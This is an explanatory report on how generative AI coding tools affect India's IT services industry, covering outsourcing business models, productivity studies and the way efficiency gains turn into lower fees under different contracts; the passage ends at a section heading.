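# Generative AI and India's IT services industry: productivity, outcome-based pricing and pressure on fees

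## How does Indian IT outsourcing make its money?

India's information technology (IT) services industry builds, runs and maintains software and computer systems for other companies, most of them in the United States and Europe. Over three decades it became one of the country's main exporters by having engineers in India do work for which clients would have paid much higher wages at home. The wider technology sector accounts for nearly 7% of India's gross domestic product, according to *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

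The industry has long charged largely for its engineers' time, and generative AI, which produces text and code on request, can reduce the time that software takes. A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, with limited supervision. It reads the existing code, changes it, runs tests and tries again. The chief executive of Cognizant, which has most of its staff in India, said on the firm's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that over 30% of its developers' effort was now AI-assisted and agentic. How much the time saved reduces the client's bill depends on what the client has bought and under which contract.

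### What the firms sell, and why from India

The core of the business is application development and maintenance. An IT services firm, or vendor, writes the software behind a bank's lending or an insurer's claims, then spends years fixing faults in it and adapting it to new rules. Vendors also manage infrastructure, which means servers, networks, cloud accounts and their security. In business process work, they take over back-office tasks such as accounting and customer service. Their consultants advise clients on which systems to buy and how to reorganise around them. For example, Cognizant's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports 2025 revenue of $13.5 billion from consulting, development, systems integration and testing, and the other $7.6 billion from maintenance, infrastructure and business process work.

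India's IT services industry earns 80–90% of its revenue from the US and Europe, according to *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026), a half-yearly update from the Indian credit rating agency ICRA. Cognizant earns three-quarters of its revenue from North America, and 59% from clients in health care and finance.

Lower wages are the main reason the work moved to India. A rough guide to market rates from Kanerika, itself a vendor, puts the cost to the client of a mid-level engineer in India at $28–45 an hour. It puts the cost of an engineer employed in the US at $170,000–190,000 a year including benefits and overheads, or $82–91 for each paid hour. Cognizant's accounts show the same gap in a vendor's own costs. The firm had 256,900 of its 351,600 employees (73%) in India at the end of 2025, but only about 23% of its operating costs were in rupees. That is roughly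 $16,000 a year for each employee in India, including offices and other local expenses.

The industry needed a large supply of trained engineers as well as cheap labour, and NITI Aayog credits both the quality and the low cost of the talent pool. The trade body Nasscom put India's share of global sourcing at 58% in FY25, the Indian financial year from April 2024 to March 2025, ThePrint reported. NITI Aayog puts India's share of a much wider market, all technology services sold worldwide, at nearly 20%.

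### Contracts

A time-and-materials contract bills the client for hours worked at agreed rates, so a longer project means a larger bill. In Outlook Business' *AI Pushes IT Services to Outcome-Based Deals as Clients Demand Results*, Biswajeet Mahapatra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives the example of $50 an hour for a developer and $25 for a tester. He says clients accepted this arrangement because they often began with only a broad idea of what they wanted and changed the requirements along the way, so neither side could sensibly fix a price.

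Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for a defined piece of work, however many hours it takes. The vendor bears the cost of any overrun and keeps the savings if the work takes fewer hours than planned. The price is still based on labour. When Cognizant develops software for a fixed fee, it books revenue in proportion to its labour costs, so once it has spent 40% of the labour cost it expects, it records 40% of the fee.

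Cognizant earns less than half of its revenue by charging for hours. Time-and-materials work brought in 43% in 2025, down from 46% in 2023. Fixed-price work brought in 47%, and fees per transaction or by volume, such as a charge for each claim processed, brought in 9%. K Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, told analysts that some clients start on time and materials and move to a fixed price once they have seen how a project develops. Another type of contract, the outcome-based contract, makes some or all of the fee depend on a measured result.

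Maintenance and infrastructure contracts commonly run for several years, and clients win most of their price cuts when they renegotiate terms at renewal. Clients seldom find it easy to leave, though. Cognizant tells investors that if a large client ended its services, the transition would typically be long and revenue would decline gradually. Cognizant also spreads its set-up costs over the expected life of the client relationship, including renewals, so it plans on keeping the work beyond the first contract.

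### From hours to profit

Business Today's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* describes the old formula as simple: win a deal abroad, send the work to India, add people and bill more hours. For hourly work, the arithmetic is

revenue = engineers × working hours × utilisation × hourly rate.

Utilisation is the share of staff time that clients pay for. Staff spend the rest training, on leave between projects or waiting on the "bench" for their next assignment. Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts utilisation at 84.1% for the last quarter of 2025, or 80.0% with trainees included. It also shows that engineers in India did 76.9% of the work and colleagues at or near the client's offices did the rest.

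This example uses a team of 100 with a similar split. Each engineer has 2,000 working hours a year, and clients pay for 80% of them. The rates and costs below are illustrative round numbers, though the Indian rate is within Kanerika's range and the Indian cost is a little above Cognizant's average.

| | In India | In the US | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Billed hours per engineer | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
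| Hourly rate | $30 | $85 | |
| Revenue | $3.6m | $3.4m | $7.0m |
| Yearly cost per engineer | $20,000 | $130,000 | |
| Staff cost | $1.5m | $3.25m | $4.75m |
| Sales, management and other overheads | | | $1.05m |
| Operating profit | | | $1.2m |

The margin is 17%, close to the 16.1% that Cognizant earned in 2025. Almost all of the surplus comes from India, where the team earns $2.1 million more than its engineers cost. The US engineers, who are there to deal with the client, barely cover their own cost.

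If utilisation slips from 80% to 75%, the firm loses about $440,000 of revenue while its wage bill stays the same, so its profit falls by more than a third.

Profit also depends on the average wage, which vendors hold down with a staffing pyramid of many low-paid junior engineers under a few senior ones. Business Standard's *Pyramid or diamond?* describes the traditional form as a broad base of fresh graduates with a large bench ready for deployment. If the team in the example had fewer juniors, so that the average engineer in India cost $24,000 instead of $20,000, profit would fall by a quarter at unchanged rates. Vendors also need to keep hiring graduates, because juniors expect raises as they gain experience, and without new graduates below them the average wage gradually rises.

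The formula also explains why revenue grew with headcount for so long. Competition limits hourly rates, and utilisation cannot rise far above the mid-80s because engineers need time to train and change projects, so vendors grew mainly by adding engineers. Doubling the team in the example doubles revenue to $14 million. The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, says headcount was a leading indicator of revenue at the large firms for three decades, until the link visibly broke in FY26. Business Standard (2026) reported Nasscom estimates of 6.1% revenue growth but only 2.3% headcount growth for that year. These estimates include hardware and other businesses that need fewer people per dollar of revenue, so they are weak evidence about software work.

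If AI reduces the hours a job takes and the hourly rate does not rise, revenue from that job falls. This effect is called AI deflation.

### The firms

The Asian Age's *AI Reshapes, Not Shrinks Indian IT* lists five companies as the industry's leaders. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), part of the Tata group, is the largest. Infosys, in Bengaluru, had revenue of $20.2 billion in FY26 and an operating margin of 20.3%, according to Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026). HCLTech is strong in infrastructure management and engineering, and also sells its own software products. Wipro, also in Bengaluru, offers much the same services as Infosys on a smaller scale. Tech Mahindra, part of the Mahindra group, began by working for telephone companies.

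Cognizant is based in New Jersey and listed on Nasdaq, but its workforce makes it a close rival of the five. Its 2025 revenue was $21.1 billion, slightly more than that of Infosys. Mid-sized firms such as Coforge, Persistent Systems and Hexaware compete for many of the same clients with far fewer staff.

All of these outsourcing firms also compete with their own customers. A global capability centre (GCC) is an office in India that a foreign company owns and staffs itself instead of hiring a vendor. Cognizant lists GCCs among its competitors but also sells clients help in setting them up.

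### How big is the industry?

Published figures for the industry's yearly revenue range from $265 billion to $315 billion, mostly because they differ in year and coverage.

| Revenue | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $265 billion | Probably FY25 | Services and software products, apparently without hardware |
| $282.6 billion | FY25, first estimate | The same, plus hardware |
| $297 billion | FY25, revised | Hardware included |
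| $315 billion | FY26, estimate | Hardware included |

The $282.6 billion comes from Nasscom's *The Tech Industry in India likely to reach milestone $300Bn Revenue* (2025). It consists of $137.1 billion from IT services, $54.6 billion from business process work, $55.7 billion from engineering research and development (designing products and the software inside them for manufacturers), $16.1 billion from software products and $19.2 billion from hardware. The total without hardware is about $263 billion, which is very probably the basis of NITI Aayog's $265 billion, although a chart in the roadmap labels that figure 2024. NITI Aayog cites the same Nasscom review and puts services and business process work at about $190 billion, which also matches Nasscom's breakdown.

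A year later Nasscom raised its FY25 figure to $297 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. The FY26 estimate of $315 billion in Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) is 6.1% higher than this revised figure. Comparing it with the old figure of $282.6 billion would overstate growth at more than 11%.

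None of these totals measures what Indian vendors earn from clients abroad. Nasscom put exports at $224.4 billion in its first FY25 estimate and attributed half of that to multinationals, including their GCCs. That leaves about $112 billion for Indian service providers. Pressure on vendors' fees affects this smaller sum. When a GCC replaces a vendor, the vendor loses the work, but the industry's total can stay the same.

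### Growth since 2015

NITI Aayog divides the past decade into three periods. From 2015 to 2020, the Indian industry grew by 6–7% a year as companies abroad moved to cloud computing and replaced their main business systems. The pandemic then made businesses move online quickly, and growth rose to 11–13% a year between 2020 and 2022, with a peak of 16.7% in 2021. From 2022 to 2024, it fell to 7–8%.

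The last average makes recent growth look stronger than it was. It combines 10.6% in 2023 with 5.2% in 2024, and the 2023 figure may partly reflect a change in counting, since Nasscom restated the revenue of GCCs for FY24. The large vendors have grown more slowly than the industry as a whole. NITI Aayog puts their recent growth at about 3–5%, and ICRA's sample of Indian IT services companies grew by 3.6% in FY25.

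NITI Aayog attributes the slowdown to economic uncertainty in the main markets, early disruption from AI and changes in how companies develop software, but does not estimate the share of each. Weak demand must explain a good part of it, because growth in the global market also fell, from 12.8% in 2021 to 4% in both 2023 and 2024, and much of that fall came before coding agents were widely used.

Industry executives helped shape the roadmap. Its expert council included the chief executives of Tech Mahindra, the business process firm Genpact and the automotive software firm KPIT, the managing director of Persistent Systems, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey and a senior vice president of Nasscom. The figures for past growth draw on data from Nasscom and the research firms Gartner and IDC. The projections rely more heavily on "expert conversations" and support a case for government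 help that would benefit the industry, so they deserve more caution.

The government hopes the sector will reach $750–850 billion in yearly revenue by 2035, which would take growth of more than 10% a year. NITI Aayog expects 5–7%. It estimates that existing lines of business will add $150–180 billion by 2035 if they grow at 4–5% a year, and that new ones, such as AI agents and software products, will add another $100–120 billion. That would bring the total to $500–580 billion, some $250–300 billion short of the target. Even this estimate assumes that the new businesses succeed and that the old ones grow at least as fast as the large vendors have recently.

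## How much does AI raise engineers' output?

The size of AI deflation depends first on how much more an engineer gets done with AI. Engineers with coding agents clearly write more code. Researchers who tracked that code through to finished software found much smaller gains, and across 718 firms they could not distinguish the gain from zero.

### Adoption and company claims

By mid-2026, Infosys, TCS and Wipro each had more than 100,000 employees on Microsoft 365 Copilot, about twice as many as in December 2025, according to People Matters' *Infosys, TCS and Wipro now have 300,000+ employees using Copilot*. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant for work such as reports and meetings, separate from GitHub Copilot, the coding tool in several of the studies below. Its rollout is therefore weak evidence about how fast vendors write software.

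Wipro says more than 95% of its users are active each month, and Infosys says more than 91%. TCS says that teams with Copilot reported productivity gains of 20–25% in research and content creation, and 25–35% shorter cycle times for selected work. Wipro says it saves more than 250,000 working days a quarter. Spread over 100,000 users, that is two and a half days each, or about 4% of a quarter's working time. Wipro also reports 23 AI-assisted actions per user per week, so each action would save about four minutes. These figures are believable, but they cover office work in general.

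Some published figures show only how much software engineers use AI, such as Cognizant's figure of over 30% for AI-assisted effort. Outside the industry, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US, more than in other countries. Neither figure measures productivity, because an engineer can spend as long checking AI-written code as it would have taken to write.

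### Trials with individual developers

Randomised trials are the best way to separate a tool's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the IT services firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies chose at random which developers could use GitHub Copilot first and made the others wait. The 2022–23 version used in the trials could only autocomplete code.

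The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a piece of code that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the shared program. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more. If pull requests stayed the same size, each took about 21% less time.

The trials were noisy, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide. These intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors, are roughly the ranges of true effects that fit the data.

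| Trial | Dates | Change in completed pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The Accenture trial is the most relevant because Accenture competes with the Indian vendors for the same kind of work. It covered 320 developers in the firm's Southeast Asian offices, who completed a pull request in only about 13% of the weeks that the researchers observed. With so little data, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of almost a fifth in completed pull requests to a rise of more than half. Developers also compiled their code 92% more often with Copilot, but the share of successful attempts fell by 17%. They may have been accepting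 suggestions and then running the code to see whether it worked.

Accenture had started another trial but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The records of who had used Copilot were missing, so Cui and colleagues filled them in using a conservative assumption. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

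All these estimates apply to developers who used the tool. About 30–40% of those with access never tried it during the trials, so the average gain across everyone with access was smaller. At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers adopted Copilot more often and seem to have gained more from it. Indian vendors employ many junior developers, so they may have had more to gain from autocomplete than Microsoft did.

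A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had the opposite result. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with an early agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

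With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Their mistake is a reason to distrust self-reported productivity figures, including those from TCS.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted software development, suggests that AI speeds up work on new code but that the gain shrinks or reverses on mature code, though it notes that no study has been designed to test this. If this is right, it matters a great deal for Indian vendors, who earn much of their revenue from maintaining old systems. But the slowdown METR found may not apply to their engineers, because METR's developers already knew their code extremely well. An engineer who joins a client's project without that knowledge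 has more to learn from a tool that can search and explain the code.

Differences in measurement may also explain part of the gap between the trials. A developer with AI can split the same work into more pull requests, which would inflate the gain in the company trials. METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so that trial did not have this problem.

#### METR's follow-up

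METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

In February 2026, METR called these results an unreliable signal of the true effect (METR, 2026). Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound.

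METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers did not finish tasks once they learned that they could not use AI.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average, although it cannot show by how much.

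### From code to finished software

Clients want working software, and a vendor can write code faster without delivering a system sooner. Two large studies followed the gains beyond coding.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The records cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, but it is a less secure basis for comparison than random assignment.

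Coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

The researchers measured finished work by counting the tasks that teams closed in Jira, a project tracker, once the code was in use, as well as completed features and projects. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that teams were taking on bigger tasks, which would have hidden a gain in the counts.

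A firm could also use AI to produce the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

This allows for a larger productivity gain than the headline result suggests. If finished work had risen by the full 12% and the number of engineers had fallen by the full 13.8%, output per engineer would have risen by about 30%. It is unlikely that both were at their limits, but a gain of about 10% could easily go undetected. The study also treats a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool, which lowers the estimates.

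In an article on an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may put the time they save into more testing, overdue repairs or harder problems. That could improve the software without increasing the number of features, but it would not reduce a vendor's costs. A vendor on a fixed-price contract saves money only if it moves the engineers to other paid work or employs fewer of them.

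*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger effects on coding. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They had adopted AI autocomplete in 2022 or AI agents in 2025. Each adopter was compared with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

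Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The effect shrank at each later stage of production.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
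| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but produced only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of the software that others can install. Agents that work alongside the developer had a similar effect on their own, raising lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

The largest of these numbers are poor guides to a vendor's productivity. The researchers averaged percentage changes across individuals, so an occasional programmer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. They also did not assign the tools at random, and some developers may have adopted an agent just as they began a busy period. However, the researchers found very small effects when they applied the same method to two programming tools without AI, so busy periods probably explain little of the result.

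A more serious limitation is that the data come from public projects, which leaves out the private business software that Indian vendors build and maintain. The estimate for releases also covers only developers who had released something shortly before they adopted the tool. Still, the two studies used different data and methods, and both found that most of the coding gain disappeared before the software was finished.

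Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### The review bottleneck

Before a team uses new code, someone usually has to check that it works and does not break anything else. An AI agent can produce a large change in minutes, but the reviewer still has to understand it. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

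Total review time is the number of pull requests multiplied by the average time each takes to check. In the study, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. If each also took 10% longer to check (an illustrative figure), total review time would rise by 35%. Either senior engineers would do less of their other work or finished code would wait in a queue.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reported a talk in June 2026 by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, one of the most popular coding agents. She said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks. O'Reilly also described data on 28 million automated build and test runs from the software company CircleCI. Activity on new code was very high, but the amount that teams merged into their main programs was flat or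 falling.

Demirer and colleagues express the bottleneck in a formula. Suppose AI multiplies the material that reaches a stage of production by a factor A, while the human effort at that stage stays the same. The output of the stage then rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming material in the stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, again only as an illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

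Once code is plentiful, writing more of it achieves almost nothing. An agent that reliably reviews code or prepares releases would help more than one that writes code faster. The researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves, according to *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's article about the study.

Vendors probably face an additional delay because many changes need the client's approval. A bank, for example, may require its own security checks and acceptance tests before it deploys code that handles customers' accounts. Giving the vendor's engineers better tools does not shorten those steps.

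### What faster coding saves on a whole project

The same limit applies to billed hours. In a 1,000-hour project, for example, engineers might spend 300 hours writing code and 700 working out requirements, designing the system, reviewing, testing, installing the software and talking to the client. The 30% share for coding is an assumption, and the actual share will vary between projects.

| Hours | Without AI | Coding takes half the time | Coding is instant | Total effort falls by 70% |
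|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 700 | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | 300 |
| Saving | | 15% | 30% | 70% |

Suppose coding takes 300 hours of a 1,000-hour project. If AI halves the coding time, total effort falls by 15%. Even if coding took no time, effort would fall by only 30%. The saving is smaller if AI slows other work. If code review takes 100 of the other 700 hours, and reviewers need 20% longer because nobody on the team wrote the code by hand, review takes 20 more hours and the 15% saving falls to 13%.

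Some vendors promise clients productivity gains of 70% to 80%. If coding takes up 300 hours of a 1,000-hour project, a vendor that wanted to cut total effort by 70% would have to remove all the coding and 400 of the other 700 hours, or 57%. If AI only halved the coding time, the vendor would have to remove 79% of the other hours. Even if coding took up half of the project, the vendor would have to remove all of it and 40% of the rest. It would have to use AI for much of the testing, review and requirements work, and the client would have to accept the results with far less human checking.

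A 70% productivity gain could also mean that engineers produce 70% more per hour. This is a milder claim, because the same project would then take 41% fewer hours, not 70% fewer. If coding took no time, the vendor in the example would need to save only 16% of the time spent on everything else. A client should ask which meaning a vendor intends, since the project would take about 590 hours if output per hour rises 70% and 300 if hours fall 70%.

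None of the completed studies measured a 70% fall in the effort needed for a whole project. But they mostly observed teams that had added AI to their existing way of working, and a vendor that reorganises its work around agents might save more. *Mapping AI into Production*, which reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, suggests that many firms have not found all the places where AI could help. Startups that were told how other firms had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it than the rest, many of them in product development and strategy.

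### Do the studies understate today's agents?

Most of these studies tested tools older than the agents available in late 2026. Cui and colleagues tested autocomplete from 2022 and 2023. METR found a slowdown with tools from early 2025, and the developers in the GitHub study had adopted their agents by the end of that year. Chen and Stratton's data continue to March 2026, but many of the months in which firms used agents were earlier.

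The studies therefore probably understate how much current agents speed up coding. In the GitHub data, each generation of tools had a larger effect than the one before. Within a year, METR's returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking an estimated 18% less time, although the second estimate is unreliable.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much this raises the total output of Anthropic's researchers. In his simplest model, output is multiplied by M^β, where M is the multiple by which code increased and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If M is 8 and β is one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

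Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI may write longer code for the same result. If AI-written code were 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the gain in Kwa's more detailed model would be about twofold. Staff may also be producing nice-to-have tools that nobody would have written by hand.

Vendors will probably gain less from the same agents. Anthropic's researchers can use additional code to run more experiments, but a vendor usually has to deliver an agreed piece of software, and the client will not pay for code it did not order. If the amount of software is fixed and coding takes half the time, even instant coding can only double output per person. If coding takes 30% of the time, the maximum increase is 43%.

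It is harder to say how much the older studies understate the gain in finished software. Faster agents send more code to the same reviewers, which would widen the gap between code written and software released, while agents that test and correct their own work would narrow it. The second effect will probably become the larger one as the tools improve, but the published data end too early to show whether it already has.

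### An experiment at an Indian IT services firm

No completed study has published results for an Indian vendor's staff. The most relevant evidence may come from an experiment that Stanford researchers ran in August 2026 at a major IT services and consulting firm based in India. They randomised 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend, according to the experiment's entry in a public trial registry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

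The experiment took one day, split into two blocks of three and a half hours with seven programming tasks in each. Participants added features to a document-management application whose code had never been online, so neither they nor the AI models could have seen it before. Automated tests, which the participants could not read, scored the results.

The researchers assigned 849 people to work without AI and gave another 2,977 access to GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, the weakest of three Anthropic models. The remaining 2,980 could also use the stronger models, Sonnet and Opus. Everyone received the requirements for one block as formal specifications that spelled out every rule, and for the other as transcripts of interviews in which someone without technical knowledge described what they needed. Both versions contained the same information, but participants had to work out the requirements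 themselves from the transcripts.

The registry listed no results as of early December 2026. The comparison between specifications and transcripts could be especially useful for judging vendors' promises. The researchers expect AI to help less with the transcripts. If they are right, the largest savings will come on projects where someone has already turned the client's wishes into exact instructions, and vendors will still need people for that step. If AI helps just as much with the transcripts, it can take over some of the work that the 1,000-hour example counts as "everything else".

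The results will also show which employees gain most. The sample includes developers, senior technical staff and people from departments such as sales who do not normally write code. The researchers expect AI to be more helpful to people with more coding knowledge and experience. That would favour senior engineers, whereas the Microsoft trial found larger gains among juniors. The researchers will also run the models on the same tasks without human help, to measure how much the employees add.

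The experiment could understate the gain from AI because the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, which leaves out some of the work where AI saves the most time. It could also overstate the gain, because the firm took away participants' usual AI tools without warning, and those in the group without AI may have been out of practice or annoyed. The researchers also assume that non-programmers without AI would score zero instead of measuring their score, so the comparison among developers, 542 without AI and 2,171 with it, will be more informative than an average over everyone.

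The participants had a fixed amount of time and were scored on how much they got right, so a higher score would not translate directly into fewer billed hours. The experiment also did not include code review or client approval, so it cannot show how much of the gain would remain after those stages.

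## How do productivity gains become lower fees?

AI lowers the client's bill immediately under an hourly contract, but usually only at renewal under a fixed-price contract. How much the fee falls at renewal depends partly on how much time the vendor has saved, but often more on what its rivals would charge.

### One contract under two pricing methods

Suppose a vendor maintains an insurer's claims system. The work takes 200,000 hours a year, or 125 engineers billing 1,600 hours each. The client pays $30 an hour and each hour costs the vendor $20, including overheads, so the yearly fee is $6 million and the profit is $2 million. AI then cuts the hours needed by 25%. The figures below leave out the cost of the AI tools.

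| | Fee | Vendor's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| Time and materials, freed staff move to other paid work | $4.5m | $3.0m | $1.5m |
| Time and materials, freed staff sit idle | $4.5m | $4.0m | $0.5m |
| Fixed price, freed staff move to other paid work | $6.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Fixed price, freed staff sit idle | $6.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m |

Becoming more efficient cuts the vendor's profit by a quarter under hourly billing but raises it by half under a fixed price, until the contract is renewed. This gives vendors a good reason to introduce AI on fixed-price work first.

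If the client then wins a 25% cut at renewal, the fixed fee also drops to $4.5 million and the profit to $1.5 million. The fee has fallen by $1.5 million and the vendor's costs by only $1 million, so the pass-through is 150%. The difference is the profit that the client no longer pays on the 50,000 hours AI removed. If the vendor gave back only the $1 million it saved, it would charge $5 million, a 17% cut, and still earn a profit of $2 million. A promise to "pass on the productivity gain" could mean a fee of either $4.5 million or $5 million.

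All of this depends on whether the vendor can find other paid work for the 31 or so engineers the client no longer needs, who cost $1 million a year. If it cannot, the fixed-price contract earns no more than before and the hourly contract earns only $500,000. Most vendors also have thinner margins than in this example. If each hour cost $25, for a margin of 17%, the hourly contract with idle staff would lose $500,000 a year.

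If other clients pay $30 an hour for the 50,000 spare hours, the vendor is back to $6 million in revenue and $2 million in profit, but it has to sell a third more work to get there.

Tech Mahindra has redeployed staff in this way. On its *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), an analyst noted that the firm's IT services headcount had fallen 7% in a year, while total revenue had risen 6.1%. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive, said AI tools had raised productivity on fixed-price contracts. The firm had moved some of the freed staff to other projects and replaced fewer of the people who left. He also said productivity on those contracts had been below expectations, so some of the gain may have come from fixing old inefficiencies.

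Staff turnover makes this easier. Infosys reported attrition of 13% for the June 2026 quarter. At that yearly rate, a team of 125 would lose about 16 people in one year and 30 in two, so a vendor could shrink the team by 25% in about two years without layoffs. The vendor could move much faster if only a few of its contracts needed fewer people, because the freed staff could fill vacancies on the others.

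### How the parties settle on a fee

A vendor will not work below cost for long, and a client will not pay more than its best alternative would cost. That alternative may be a bid from a rival or the client's own staff using AI tools. The fee therefore lies somewhere between the vendor's cost, C, and the cost of the client's alternative, A:

fee = C + s × (A − C),

where s is the share of the gap that the vendor can keep. AI lowers both C and A.

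In the example, suppose a rival would also charge $6 million before AI, and switching would cost the client the equivalent of $500,000 a year because the new vendor would have to learn the system. The client's alternative then costs $6.5 million. At a fee of $6 million, the current vendor keeps 80% of the gap. If the rival can use AI to cut its bid by 25%, the alternative falls to $5 million.

| | Vendor's cost | Client's alternative | Fee | Profit |
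|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $4.0m | $6.5m | $6.0m | $2.0m |
| Only this vendor uses AI | $3.0m | $6.5m | $5.8m | $2.8m |
| Only the rival uses AI | $4.0m | $5.0m | $4.8m | $0.8m |
| Both use AI | $3.0m | $5.0m | $4.6m | $1.6m |

The vendor's own use of AI lowers the fee by $200,000, while the rival's use lowers it by $1.2 million. A vendor with less bargaining power would have to pass more of its own saving on to the client. A vendor cannot protect its fees by avoiding AI, because its client can switch to a rival that uses it.

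Jayesh Sanghrajka, the chief financial officer of Infosys, described this pressure on the firm's results call for the last quarter of FY26. He said that competition had intensified and "the productivity will get passed back to the client largely", but that AI work was coming at better prices. The Daily Brief attributes the difference to clients' ability to compare offers. Clients can measure the saving on existing services, and rival vendors can match the offer, but clients are still working out what new AI projects are worth.

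The pressure falls mainly on large incumbents, according to a report by the brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities, described in *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). An incumbent that cuts its fee from $6 million to $4.6 million loses $1.4 million of revenue, while a challenger that wins the contract at the lower price gains $4.6 million.

#### Doing the work in-house

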